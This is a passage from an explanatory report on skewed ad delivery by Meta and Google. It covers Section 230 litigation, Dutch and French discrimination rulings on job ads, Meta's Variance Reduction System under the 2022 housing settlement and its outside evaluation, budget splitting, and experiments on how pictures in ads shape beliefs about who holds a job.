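Meta's broadest defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Under this law, a person defamed in a Facebook post can generally sue the author but not Facebook. Meta argued that it could not be liable for publishing the ads because colleges had supplied them.

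Judge Williams used a federal appeals court's three-part test, under which Section 230 protects a company if it is an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. She focused on the third part and followed another judge of the same court, in an earlier case against Meta, in holding that Section 230 covers only harm that originates in particular content from third parties.

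The Equal Rights Center blamed the harm on Meta's decision about who should get the college ads, not on the ads themselves, so Section 230 did not end the case. Judge Williams rejected the possible defense that there would be no harm without ads to steer, because an ad can be necessary for the harm without being its source.

A case about faces would give Meta a somewhat stronger version of the same argument. Meta could say that the skew originates in the advertiser's content, because the advertiser chooses the photograph and, in the portrait experiments, changing the face changed the audience. But the name of a college is also the advertiser's content, and changing the college changed the audience in the audit too. A photograph of a white nurse does not harm a Black user who never receives it. If the harm comes from Meta's use of the photograph to choose viewers, Judge Williams's reasoning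 should apply.

It is less clear how much her ruling depends on the allegation that Meta uses race. She repeatedly described the harm as steering based on users' "actual or perceived race". A delivery system may instead predict clicks from past behaviour, without any data labelled as race. The complaint covers this possibility by also referring to proxies for race, and a disparate-impact claim does not require intent. But the second claim, that Meta misled users by not disclosing the role of race, would be harder to prove if Meta could show that its system did not use race or a close substitute for it.

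Other courts are free to disagree. Judge Williams sits on a trial court, and she noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the District's highest court had decided the point about third-party content. Two federal rulings from 2026 came out in Meta's favour, although both concerned scams:

- In June, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, Judge George Russell III in Baltimore held that Section 230 protected Meta from a claim over fraudulent property ads. The plaintiffs said that scammers had occupied houses they did not own and then advertised them.
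- In March, as Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, reported, a federal judge in California dismissed a claim over fraudulent investment ads because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create them.

In both cases the ads were fraudulent, so the harm came from what the scammers had published. The Baltimore plaintiffs also argued that Meta's demographic questions and algorithm made it partly responsible. Judge Russell replied that they had not alleged that the ads were discriminatory, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Suit Against Meta Over Ads For Counterfeits*. A discrimination case could therefore end differently.

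The California judge's reasoning could still cause difficulty. If a court asks whether Meta helped to create the ad, an employer's own photograph suggests that the employer created it. The answer might be different if Meta's software generated the person in the picture.

### Which audience to compare

Even without Section 230, a plaintiff would have to show that the face in the ad put a group at a disadvantage. In the college case, the alleged disadvantage is fairly easy to describe, because Black users get more ads for one kind of college and fewer for a kind that the Equal Rights Center considers better. When a picture skews an ad's delivery, there may be no second kind of ad to compare it with.

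In the portrait experiment, even the ads with white faces reached a mostly Black audience, although the target list was evenly split. A judge who saw only those ads would conclude that Black users had received more than their share. Most employers don't run a second ad with a different face, so to show the picture's effect, a plaintiff would need an experiment like the Northeastern one or the platform's own records.

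The picture also affects which group is at a disadvantage. US discrimination law protects white people too, so an employer who pictures a Black worker to attract Black applicants could contribute to a skew that white job seekers might challenge. A court might first look at the size of the overall effect, since both the occupation and the face pictured influenced who saw the 2022 job ads.

### Global Witness's job ads

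Delivery can also be skewed when nobody appears to have signalled a preference, as in tests by the British group Global Witness that used real vacancies and gender-neutral pictures. The group ran the ads in several countries, including France and the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

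If everyone else in the second audience was a man, men's share differed by about 70 percentage points between the two kinds of job. A general shortage of men or women on Facebook could not skew delivery toward men for one kind of job and toward women for the other. The occupation alone can evidently produce a far larger gender skew than the gender of the person pictured, which made no measurable difference in the 2022 job ads.

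Global Witness first took its evidence to the British equality and data protection regulators. Schona Jolly, the barrister who wrote Global Witness's submission on equality law, said that in her opinion the facts gave rise to "a strong suspicion" that Facebook was breaking the Equality Act 2010. Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most.

### The Dutch decision

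Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, then complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the Institute decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch users.

*Indirect discrimination* means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, an employer who requires every applicant to be 180 cm tall excludes more women than men. The requirement is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

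In *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains how the Institute applied this idea. The Institute first held that offering job ads on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so the provider must not discriminate. It then accepted that Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut. The Institute found that Meta had not done so.

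This way of dividing the burden of proof suits algorithms, because only the company holds the records that might explain the result.

The Institute also decided that Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them. According to MediaLaws, the Institute was concerned that an algorithm that learns from clicks can reinforce a stereotype.

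Meta acknowledged in the proceedings that gender can be one of the data points the algorithm uses. That might suggest direct discrimination, which European law allows companies to justify only in narrow circumstances. The Institute instead treated the case as indirect discrimination, which a company can more easily defend if it shows that the practice is necessary and that it has dealt with the harm.

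The complaint succeeded only in part. Global Witness had also found that some ads went more to certain age groups, but the Institute did not find age discrimination, Bureau Clara Wichmann's lawyer Berty Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı.

### Meta's defence

Meta argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In its public defence, quoted by MediaLaws, the company said it does not let advertisers target job, housing or credit ads by gender, and that it works with outside experts on algorithmic fairness. Global Witness had not complained about targeting, however, and its tests concerned how ads were delivered.

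Facebook's earlier claim that it shows people the ads that interest them most is more relevant. Women may on average click less on ads for mechanics' jobs, in which case not showing them these ads saves the advertiser money. But an average is weak evidence about an individual woman who wants the job, and Bannor added that a profile does not establish whether someone is suitable or qualified for it. The Institute's duty of care requires Meta to check how its predictions affect men and women and to correct those that promote stereotypes, but not to ignore interest altogether.

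### The French decision and what followed

On 10 October 2025 the Défenseur des Droits, France's independent equality watchdog, similarly found that Facebook's system for distributing job ads indirectly discriminates by treating users differently because of their gender. Two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the complaint, working with Global Witness.

The watchdog recommended that Meta's Irish subsidiary and Facebook France make their job advertising non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report what they had done, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Some other reports describe this as a deadline for fixing the system. A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

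HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* describes the ruling as the second by a European body to find that a platform's algorithm discriminates by gender, after the Dutch one. This is more accurate than the complainants' statement that it appeared to be the first such finding by a European regulator.

Neither decision has forced a visible change. The Dutch Institute's opinions are not legally binding, and the French decision contained recommendations. Anadolu Ajansı covered both decisions in October 2026, a year after the French one, and reported no corrective step by Meta in either country. If the complainants go to court, they could cite both decisions as official findings based on the same kind of test.

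### What the European decisions imply for faces

The European reasoning would apply to skew caused by a picture. An indirect discrimination claim depends on the disadvantage and its justification, so a complainant would have to show only that choosing viewers by predicted response keeps a group from seeing job ads, not that Meta's software recognises race or gender in a face. Meta would then have to justify the practice. It could argue that the employer chose the picture, but the Institute based Meta's duty of care on the service Meta itself provides, which includes deciding who sees the ad.

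The same Institute has already dealt with an algorithm that sorts pictures of people. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyses the Institute's 2023 decision on Breeze, a Dutch dating app that suspected its matching algorithm was discriminating against dark-skinned users. The Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination.

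Breeze is a useful precedent for race, but the people disadvantaged in that case were those the app showed to others, whereas in job advertising they are the people who don't receive the ad. Breeze is closer to the experiment with wedding photographs, in which Meta's budget tool spent less on pictures of darker-skinned models.

Lack of evidence would be the main obstacle to a European case about race. Bannor suspects that ethnicity and migration background also influence delivery, but Global Witness's tests could measure only gender and age. A European complainant would need a substitute for the US voter files before the burden of proof could shift to Meta. The Dutch duty to monitor could help if regulators extended it to race, but Meta would then need a way to estimate its users' race.

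## Meta's system for evening out delivery, and its alternatives

Facebook first tried to make its advertising tools fairer by withholding demographic data from one of them, but the tool still produced heavily skewed audiences. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed instead to measure the demographic make-up of each housing ad's audience and correct any skew. An outside test in 2025 found that the correction worked for ads labelled as housing but reduced the number of people they reached. The settlement expired in June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system.

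### Removing demographic data from the inputs

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let an advertiser upload a list of people, such as its customers, and target other users who resembled them. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. When they settled a year later, Facebook agreed to change the tool for ads about housing, jobs and credit. The new version, called Special Ad Audiences, ignored a user's age, gender, ZIP code, school, relationship status, and religious and political views.

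Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They drew up lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men and had both tools build an audience from each list. They then showed every audience the same ad for Google's search page. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the lookalike audience and 91.2% of those who saw it through the special audience. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% of those who saw it through the lookalike audience and over 95% through the special audience.

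The same happened with age. Lists of 18-to-24-year-olds produced audiences with an average age of about 22, whichever tool the researchers used.

To measure racial skew, the researchers used Facebook's estimates of audience size to work out how many known Black and white voters each tool selected. Starting from 10,000 Black voters in North Carolina, the lookalike tool selected 61% of a separate group of Black voters and 16% of a group of white voters. The special tool selected 62% of the Black voters and 12% of the white voters. Over 20 repetitions, though, the special tool's racial skew was slightly smaller than the lookalike tool's. Most people in these audiences were not on the researchers' voter lists, so the results only suggest that the audiences as a whole were skewed.

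Removing the fields had little effect because other data carried much of the same information. If most people who follow certain pages are women, a tool that looks for similar activity will find mostly women even without data on gender. Sapiezynski and colleagues thought the approach itself was inadequate, not that Facebook had built the tool incorrectly or broken its agreement.

An employer using the special tool could easily have been misled. The researchers used it to find people similar to Facebook's own employees, then ran a job ad. Men made up 88% of the audience, compared with 54% when the researchers started from random phone numbers. The tool also did nothing to correct skew in ad delivery. When the researchers advertised different jobs to a single, roughly balanced special audience, women made up 72% of the viewers for supermarket jobs and men made up 66% for jobs in artificial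 intelligence.

These results also bear on a rule that HUD, the US housing department, proposed in August 2019. The rule would have given companies a defence against some discrimination claims if their algorithm's inputs were not substitutes or close proxies for traits such as race. But many weak proxies can combine into a strong one, so an algorithm could pass this test and still produce a skewed audience.

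Meta later announced that it would end Special Ad Audiences for housing ads under its settlement with the government, and for job and credit ads by choice (Cormican 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*).

### The 2022 settlement

HUD's charge against Facebook in March 2019 led to a federal lawsuit, which the Justice Department filed and settled on 21 June 2022. The department described the case as its first to challenge algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time.

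The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make a housing ad's audience more closely match the make-up of the users eligible to see it. The system had to cover sex and estimated race or ethnicity. The agreement would have lapsed if the two sides had failed to agree on targets by the end of 2022. They did agree, and its term became four years.

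*Into the Unknown* dates the system to 2024 and says it also adjusts for age. But the settlement's terms do not include age, and the Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta had already built the system.

### How VRS measures an audience

Meta first calculates the *eligible ratio*, the make-up that the ad's audience should have. It counts everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days, and weights each person by the number of ads they saw. Suppose an ad targets 1,000 women who each saw 300 ads in that period and 1,000 men who each saw 200. Women received 300,000 of the 500,000 impressions, so the eligible ratio is 60% women and 40% men.

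The weighting accounts for how much each group uses Meta's platforms. Differences in use are one reason an even split is a poor benchmark. The weighting also means that a group that uses the platforms less is due a smaller share of housing ads.

Once the ad is running, Meta calculates its *delivery ratio*, the share of the ad's impressions that each group has received. The settlement's measure of skew, which it calls *variance*, is half the sum of the differences between the two ratios:

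variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|

This is different from variance in statistics. It is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two ratios to match. Here is an invented example for race:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 15% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 27% | 22% | 43% | 8% |
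| Difference | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The differences add up to 28 points, and the variance is half of that, 14%. Moving 12% of the impressions from Black to white users and 2% from Hispanic to other users would remove it.

Meta takes gender from people's profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The race estimates tend to understate skew, so an ad that appears to be within the limit on race may have a larger true variance.

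The targets apply to *coverage*, Meta's term for the proportion of housing ads that stay within a limit. Coverage excludes ads with fewer than 300 impressions.

| Size of ad | Within 10% for gender | Within 5% for gender | Within 10% for race | Within 5% for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 impressions | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

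Meta could therefore leave 19% of its larger housing ads above the 10% limit for race and still comply.

### How VRS changes who sees the ad

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is Meta's own account of the system. When a housing ad enters the auction for a user, VRS can multiply the advertiser's bid. In the earlier example, a hospital's job ad was worth 2.9 cents for Carol and lost to a shoe ad worth 3.2 cents. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise the job ad's total value to about 3.4 cents, and Carol would see it instead.

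The system predicts whether showing Carol the ad would reduce the variance, without looking up her gender or race. It bases the prediction on a numerical summary of her activity, which Meta produces without using demographic fields, and on information about which groups the ad has reached too little so far.

It learns to do this from group totals. Suppose women have received too few impressions of an ad, and the next ten go to seven women and three men. Each impression to a woman counts as +1 and each impression to a man as −1, for a total of +4. The model gets only the ten users' activity summaries and this total, which has random noise added for privacy. Over many batches, it can learn which kinds of activity tend to go with a positive score.

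VRS therefore depends on the same correlations between users' activity and their gender or race that caused Special Ad Audiences to fail. Without those correlations, the system could not determine which bids to raise.

One model handles gender and another handles race, and VRS raises the bid only if both recommend it. Otherwise, one of the two versions Meta tested leaves the bid alone, and the other lowers it, usually by enough to put the ad last in the auction. The second version might lower the bid for a Black woman if the ad had reached too few women but too many Black users.

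In a two-week test on live ads, the second version cut the number of housing ads above the 10% limit by 76% for gender and 54% for race, compared with 54% and 30% for the version that could only raise bids. Timmaraju and colleagues report only these relative reductions. If 40% of ads had been above the limit for race, for example, a 54% cut would have left about 18% above it.

### The outside test

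In their 2025 evaluation of VRS, Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, declaring it as a housing ad in one run to switch the system on. They used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. None was for housing, because Meta might have rejected a housing ad that the researchers had not declared. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and targeted lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters. Three repetitions for race and three for gender gave 36 paired comparisons.

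Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons that measured race. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons even without VRS, so the system had less to correct.

The racial result is based on voters' self-reported race, not on guesses from surnames. But the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with VRS, which could make those ads look closer to the target than they were. As a check, they estimated how many people on their lists Facebook had matched to accounts. About 43% of the matched people were Black, close to the 42% in their estimate of the eligible ratio, so the improvement is probably real.

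With VRS, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product ad, the number of viewers fell in both groups. This is known as *levelling down*, or reducing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. For example, a Black user who no longer sees an ad for a flat does not benefit when fewer white users see it too.

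The correction was much weaker when the researchers labelled the hair product ad as employment or credit. Black users received 55–60% of its impressions, down slightly from 60–65%. The eligible ratio was 42%, so the variance was roughly 13 to 18%, above the limit for housing. Meta extended VRS to these categories voluntarily and has no legally binding targets for them.

### Criticisms of the settlement's terms

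Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people a chance to see housing ads, partly because the settlement counts impressions instead of people. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, half of its impressions go to women. If the eligible audience is also half women, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad, instead.

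The targets also give every ad above the minimum size the same weight, so an ad with a million impressions counts no more than one with a thousand. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used 32,867 political ads from 2024 and assumed that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. If Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads from the limit on race, the limit would not apply to about 79% of all impressions. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, but the settlement's terms would allow it.

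The benchmark depends on the advertiser's targeting too. Timmaraju and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that Meta already restricts targeting for housing ads, and that following the advertiser's targeting keeps the ads relevant to the people who see them. But if a landlord targets an area where most residents are white, VRS will aim for a mostly white audience.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta paid and the government approved, checked compliance every four months. The Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, last updated in January 2025, lists five of Guidehouse's reports. The firm recalculated the variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplied. It did not run test ads or receive information about costs, so it could more easily catch errors in the arithmetic than in the data. It would not have discovered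 that the ads were reaching fewer people.

Meta also adds random noise to the data it gives Guidehouse, to protect users' privacy. Imana and colleagues point out that the noise makes the figures harder to check, and question what it protects. The method for guessing race is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same guess.

### Splitting the budget

A simpler way to even out an audience is to run a separate campaign for each group. Imana and colleagues compared this with VRS by dividing $20 equally among campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and spending $20 on a single campaign with VRS. In most of their 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

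Splitting a budget equally between women and men doesn't guarantee equal impressions. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 for women and $8 for men, spending $10 on each group buys 1,000 impressions for women and 1,250 for men. With the same $20, the advertiser would have to spend about $11.11 on women and $8.89 on men to buy roughly 1,111 impressions for each. Prices change, so the advertiser would need to keep adjusting the budgets.

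For housing and jobs, the larger obstacle is that platforms do not let US advertisers target demographic groups directly. The researchers got around this by uploading lists of voters, but most landlords and employers do not know the race of the people they want to reach. Meta could split the budget for them, using the same estimates of gender and race that it uses for VRS. It already splits advertisers' budgets automatically for other purposes.

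Budget splitting would also limit the influence of the picture. If a fixed share of the budget goes to each racial group, picturing a white person can't shift spending from Black users to white users. The picture could still affect which Black users see the ad and how much it costs to reach them.

The researchers suggest other changes. Meta could require that VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions, or it could pay part of the cost itself. It could also let users turn off personalised delivery for ads about housing, jobs and credit. Since December 2019, anyone has been able to search Meta's library of current housing ads, and the settlement required the company to tell users about it. The library helps people who are already looking for a home, but an ad in a feed can also reach people who aren't.

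### A trial with a state agency on Google

In *Into the Unknown*, Isabel Corpus and Allison Koenecke of Cornell University describe trying budget splitting in a real campaign. A US state agency was using Google search ads to promote a website for people who run or want to start a business. Women owned fewer businesses in the state than men, and the agency wanted its ads to reach both equally.

The agency ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024. In one, it told Google to get as many clicks as possible. In the other, it told Google to aim for *conversions*, which it defined as further clicks on useful links within the site. Men made up 55.0% of the audience for the first campaign and 48.6% for the second, excluding people whose gender Google did not know.

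Google labels each user as male, female or unknown, so splitting a campaign between men and women would miss the unknown users. Earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason to include them. Google does not let advertisers target them separately, but advertisers can add them to a campaign for men or for women.

Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two arrangements for six weeks in early 2025. In one, they ran a campaign for women alongside a campaign for men and unknown users. In the other, they ran a campaign for men alongside one for women and unknown users. Half of the money went to each side. The table gives men's share of the impressions among users with a known gender:

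| Campaign goal | Original | Split, with unknown users | Split, without unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

The researchers conclude that including unknown users reduces skew while avoiding some of the cost of a stricter split. The evidence that it reduces skew is weak. In the clicks campaign, the change from 55.0% to 54.7% is far smaller than the margin of error. The conversions campaign reached a nearly even audience, but its audience had been close to even at the start. The original and split campaigns also ran in different months, so changes in who was searching or what other advertisers paid could have affected the results.

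Leaving out unknown users roughly halved the skew in the clicks campaign, but in the conversions campaign it turned a small skew towards women into a larger one towards men. Under this stricter split, women cost more to reach than men, so an equal budget bought fewer impressions for them.

The cost results are more useful. Impressions were cheapest in the original campaigns and most expensive in the split campaigns that left out unknown users, with the other split campaigns in between. Splitting the budget therefore cost more than leaving delivery alone, which is compatible with the finding that it costs less than VRS on Meta.

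Nobody knows the gender of the unknown users, so Corpus and Koenecke also simulated several possibilities. In most of the simulations, the split that included these users still did better, but the audience skewed more towards men if the unknown users were mostly men. The ads contained only text, so the trial does not show how budget splitting would work with pictures of people.

### Ads that differ only in the face shown

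Nobody appears to have published a test of VRS on ads that differ only in the face shown. The system should be able to correct this kind of skew, because it responds to the make-up of the audience regardless of what caused the skew. But two ads can both meet the housing limit and still reach quite different audiences.

Suppose the eligible ratio is 42% Black. An ad with a white face reaches an audience that is 34% Black, and the same ad with a Black face reaches one that is 50% Black. Each has a variance of 8%, within the 10% limit, but the audiences differ by 16 points. The average gap between Black and white faces in the 2022 job ads was 10.5 points, which could remain under VRS without either ad breaking the limit.

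Meta also measures variance for each ad as a whole, so VRS would miss any matching of viewers to different pictures within a single ad.

A stronger correction would have a drawback for some employers. A lumber company might picture a Black worker so that more Black users receive its ad. If VRS worked as well for jobs as it does for housing, it would cancel most of this effect, because it reduces skew whether or not the employer wants that skew.

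### After the settlement

The settlement bound Meta from 27 June 2022, when the court approved it, and expired by its terms on 27 June 2026. There appears to be no public report of an extension. Since then, the agreement has not prevented Meta from changing VRS or switching it off.

It is not publicly known whether Meta has turned VRS off. *Into the Unknown* describes it as a working system, but Corpus and Koenecke wrote the paper before the settlement expired. Meta still seems to have special rules for ads about housing, jobs and financial products. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a small edit to Meta's page on these ads in early September. However, limits on targeting can remain in place without VRS. Outsiders could check whether VRS is still running by repeating the 2025 test. If declaring an ad as housing no longer changed the make-up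 of its audience, Meta would probably have turned the system off.

During the settlement's term, the government had promised not to sue Meta under the Fair Housing Act over related allegations. That promise has expired too, but a new federal case based on unintended discrimination, known as disparate impact, now looks unlikely because President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against it. In January 2023, by contrast, the Justice Department had said that other technology companies should take the federal monitoring of Meta as a warning that they too would be held accountable.

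The order changed the government's priorities but could not repeal the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and private groups can still bring them. States can also enforce their own laws, and the lawsuit over college ads in Washington, D.C., relies on local law.

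## What skewed pictures may do to beliefs about who is represented

Skewed delivery changes what each group of users sees, even when an advertiser's pictures are evenly mixed. Suppose a lumber company runs two ads, one picturing a Black man and the other a white man, and each gets 100 impressions. If the ads reach audiences that are 55% and 28% Black, as the lumber ads that Kaplan and colleagues ran in 2022 did, the impressions divide like this:

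| | Shown to Black users | Shown to white users |
|---|---|---|
| Ad with a Black man | 55 | 45 |
| Ad with a white man | 28 | 72 |
| Total | 83 | 117 |
| Share picturing a Black man | 66% | 38% |

Black and white users each mostly see loggers of their own race. Neither group can see the ads shown to the other, so two people could form different ideas of who works for the same company.

Lumber was the most striking job in that campaign, with a gap of 28 percentage points between the groups. Based on the average for all 11 jobs, a Black person would appear in 54% of the ads that Black users see and 43% of those that white users see, a gap of 11 points.

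An employer can't avoid the problem by matching its pictures to its workforce. Suppose 20% of the company's loggers are Black, and 20% of its impressions go to the ad with a Black man. At the same delivery rates, a Black logger would appear in 33% of the ads Black users see and 14% of the ads white users see, so neither group would see the true share.

For gender, the same calculation gives almost no gap, because changing the pictured face from a man's to a woman's had no measurable effect on who saw the job ads. However, most experiments on pictures and beliefs concern gender, and most use image search results instead of ads.

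### Estimates of who does a job

*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on ads. It reports five online experiments with 400 Americans each. In one, participants looked at eight ads for banks and then estimated what share of banking employees are men. Half of the participants saw only men in the ads, and their average estimate was 68.8%. The other half saw equal numbers of men and women, and their average estimate was 61.1%.

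The share of men in the pictures differed by 50 percentage points and the estimates differed by 7.7 points, about 15% as much. Nobody answered the question without seeing ads, so it is unclear whether the pictures of men raised the estimates or the mixed pictures lowered them.

People's existing opinions limit how much a few pictures can change their beliefs. *Representativeness and face-ism*, an article on bias in image search, cites an experiment from 2015 in which search results shifted people's perceptions of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. Participants first estimated the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they looked at sets of search results with different proportions of women and estimated again. The 7% is the weight of the pictures in the second estimate, compared with about 80% for participants' earlier opinions. Replacing an all-male set of pictures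 with an all-female set would therefore raise the estimate by about 7 percentage points.

These two experiments allow a rough estimate of how the skew in the lumber ads could affect beliefs. If between 7% and 15% of a difference in pictures carries over into beliefs, the 28-point gap would leave Black and white users about 2 to 4 points apart in their estimates of how many loggers are Black. For the average job ad, with its 11-point gap, the difference would be 1 or 2 points.

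That calculation assumes that people generalise from pictures about race as they do about gender, and the evidence for this is uneven. In another experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues showed people eight ads for luxury watches, with either only white models or equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white models. Participants then estimated the share of households of each race that earn more than $500,000 a year. The mixed ads raised the estimates for Black and white households equally, by 3.8 points. If participants were learning from the models' race, the estimate for Black households should have risen more than the estimate for white ones.

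An experiment with film posters fits the idea better. After seeing posters with actors of several races instead of only white actors, participants raised their estimates of the share of Black employees who play a leading role at work by 8.8 points and lowered the estimate for white employees by 6.7. These changes are large, given that there were only eight posters and they had nothing to do with workplaces. Some participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment, since the questions about race came right after the posters.

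### Jobs that people know little about

Pictures have more influence when people have little other information. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tested this with four occupations that most Americans don't recognise: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wigmaker). They asked 130 people whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, showed them image search results for it, and asked again. The people in the results were about 90% men for some jobs and evenly split for others.

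Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to say that a man was more likely to hold the job. Afterwards, they chose a woman 58% of the time for jobs with evenly split pictures and 31% of the time for jobs with mostly men. A 40-point difference in the pictures therefore produced a 27-point gap in the answers, an effect several times stronger than in the experiments with familiar jobs. The two measures are not strictly comparable, though, because choosing the likelier gender is cruder than estimating a percentage, and someone whose estimate moves from 49% to 51% women switches from one answer to the other.

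The mostly male pictures made little difference in this experiment, perhaps because they matched what participants already assumed. The evenly split pictures reversed that assumption. In a follow-up with 137 people, the researchers compared sets of pictures that were 90% men with sets that were 70% women, and opinions moved in both directions.

The pictures also influenced a hiring decision. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed participants a male and a female candidate for each job and asked them to pick one. Participants were about 24 percentage points more likely to pick the woman after seeing the evenly split pictures. The researchers attribute roughly two-thirds of this effect to the change in whom participants considered typical. But participants had just said who was typical, so some may have picked a candidate to match that answer.

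Most adults have some idea of who works as a nurse or a logger, but a job seeker who sees an ad from an unfamiliar hospital or lumber yard may know nothing about its staff. Skewed delivery could therefore affect beliefs about individual employers more than beliefs about whole occupations, though the experiments did not test this.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, also measured them three days later. They asked 423 Americans to search Google for descriptions of 22 occupations. One group searched for pictures, another searched for news text, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

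Ratings in the picture group were further from the neutral midpoint than those in the other two groups, by an average of 0.06. The difference was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 among people who had searched for text and −0.62 among those who had searched for pictures.

For the later check, the researchers used an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how much faster people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. Three days after the searches, the picture group still showed a stronger association than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute the test's reliability. The researchers also compared pictures with other material, not more balanced sets of pictures with less balanced ones, so the comparison can't establish how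 long a skewed set would affect beliefs.

How long the effect lasts matters because a single viewing has only a small effect. Suppose each set of ads moved a person's estimate 7% of the way towards the mix in the pictures. If none of that movement wore off, ten sets would move the estimate about halfway. If it wore off within a week, someone who saw one set a month would have roughly the same estimate at the end of the year as at the start. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that repeated exposure may have a cumulative effect, but they tested only a single exposure.

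A later experiment tested whether pictures of men and women also affect beliefs about age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan report that women look younger than men in online pictures, although US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Some of the experiment's 459 participants searched for a picture of someone in an occupation, uploaded it and estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

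Participants chose the pictures themselves, so part of this gap may reflect what they already believed. People who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.8 years lower than a control group that had not looked for pictures of workers, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.6 years higher. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for whether participants resembled the person in their picture. People apparently draw conclusions from pictures of people unlike themselves as well as people like themselves.

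This result could apply to older men, who were disproportionately shown portraits of young women in 2022. If these men, some of whom make hiring decisions, see many more young women than older ones in job ads, they may underestimate the age of women at work. No experiment has connected the two findings.

### Job seekers who see people like themselves

Pictures can also change whether people feel a job is open to them, even if their estimate of the workforce's makeup stays the same. In *Who's Watching the Race?* (2004), Avery, Hernandez and Hebl gave 194 people a brochure for a fictitious consulting firm. Every brochure had the same text, but the one employee pictured was Black, Hispanic or white. The researchers put 12 faces on two bodies in business clothes so that the result did not depend on one photograph.

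Black and Hispanic participants found the firm more attractive when the brochure pictured a minority employee. White participants responded about equally to all three groups pictured. Minority participants' preference seemed to come from feeling similar to the employee, though the researchers measured this feeling in only about half of their sample.

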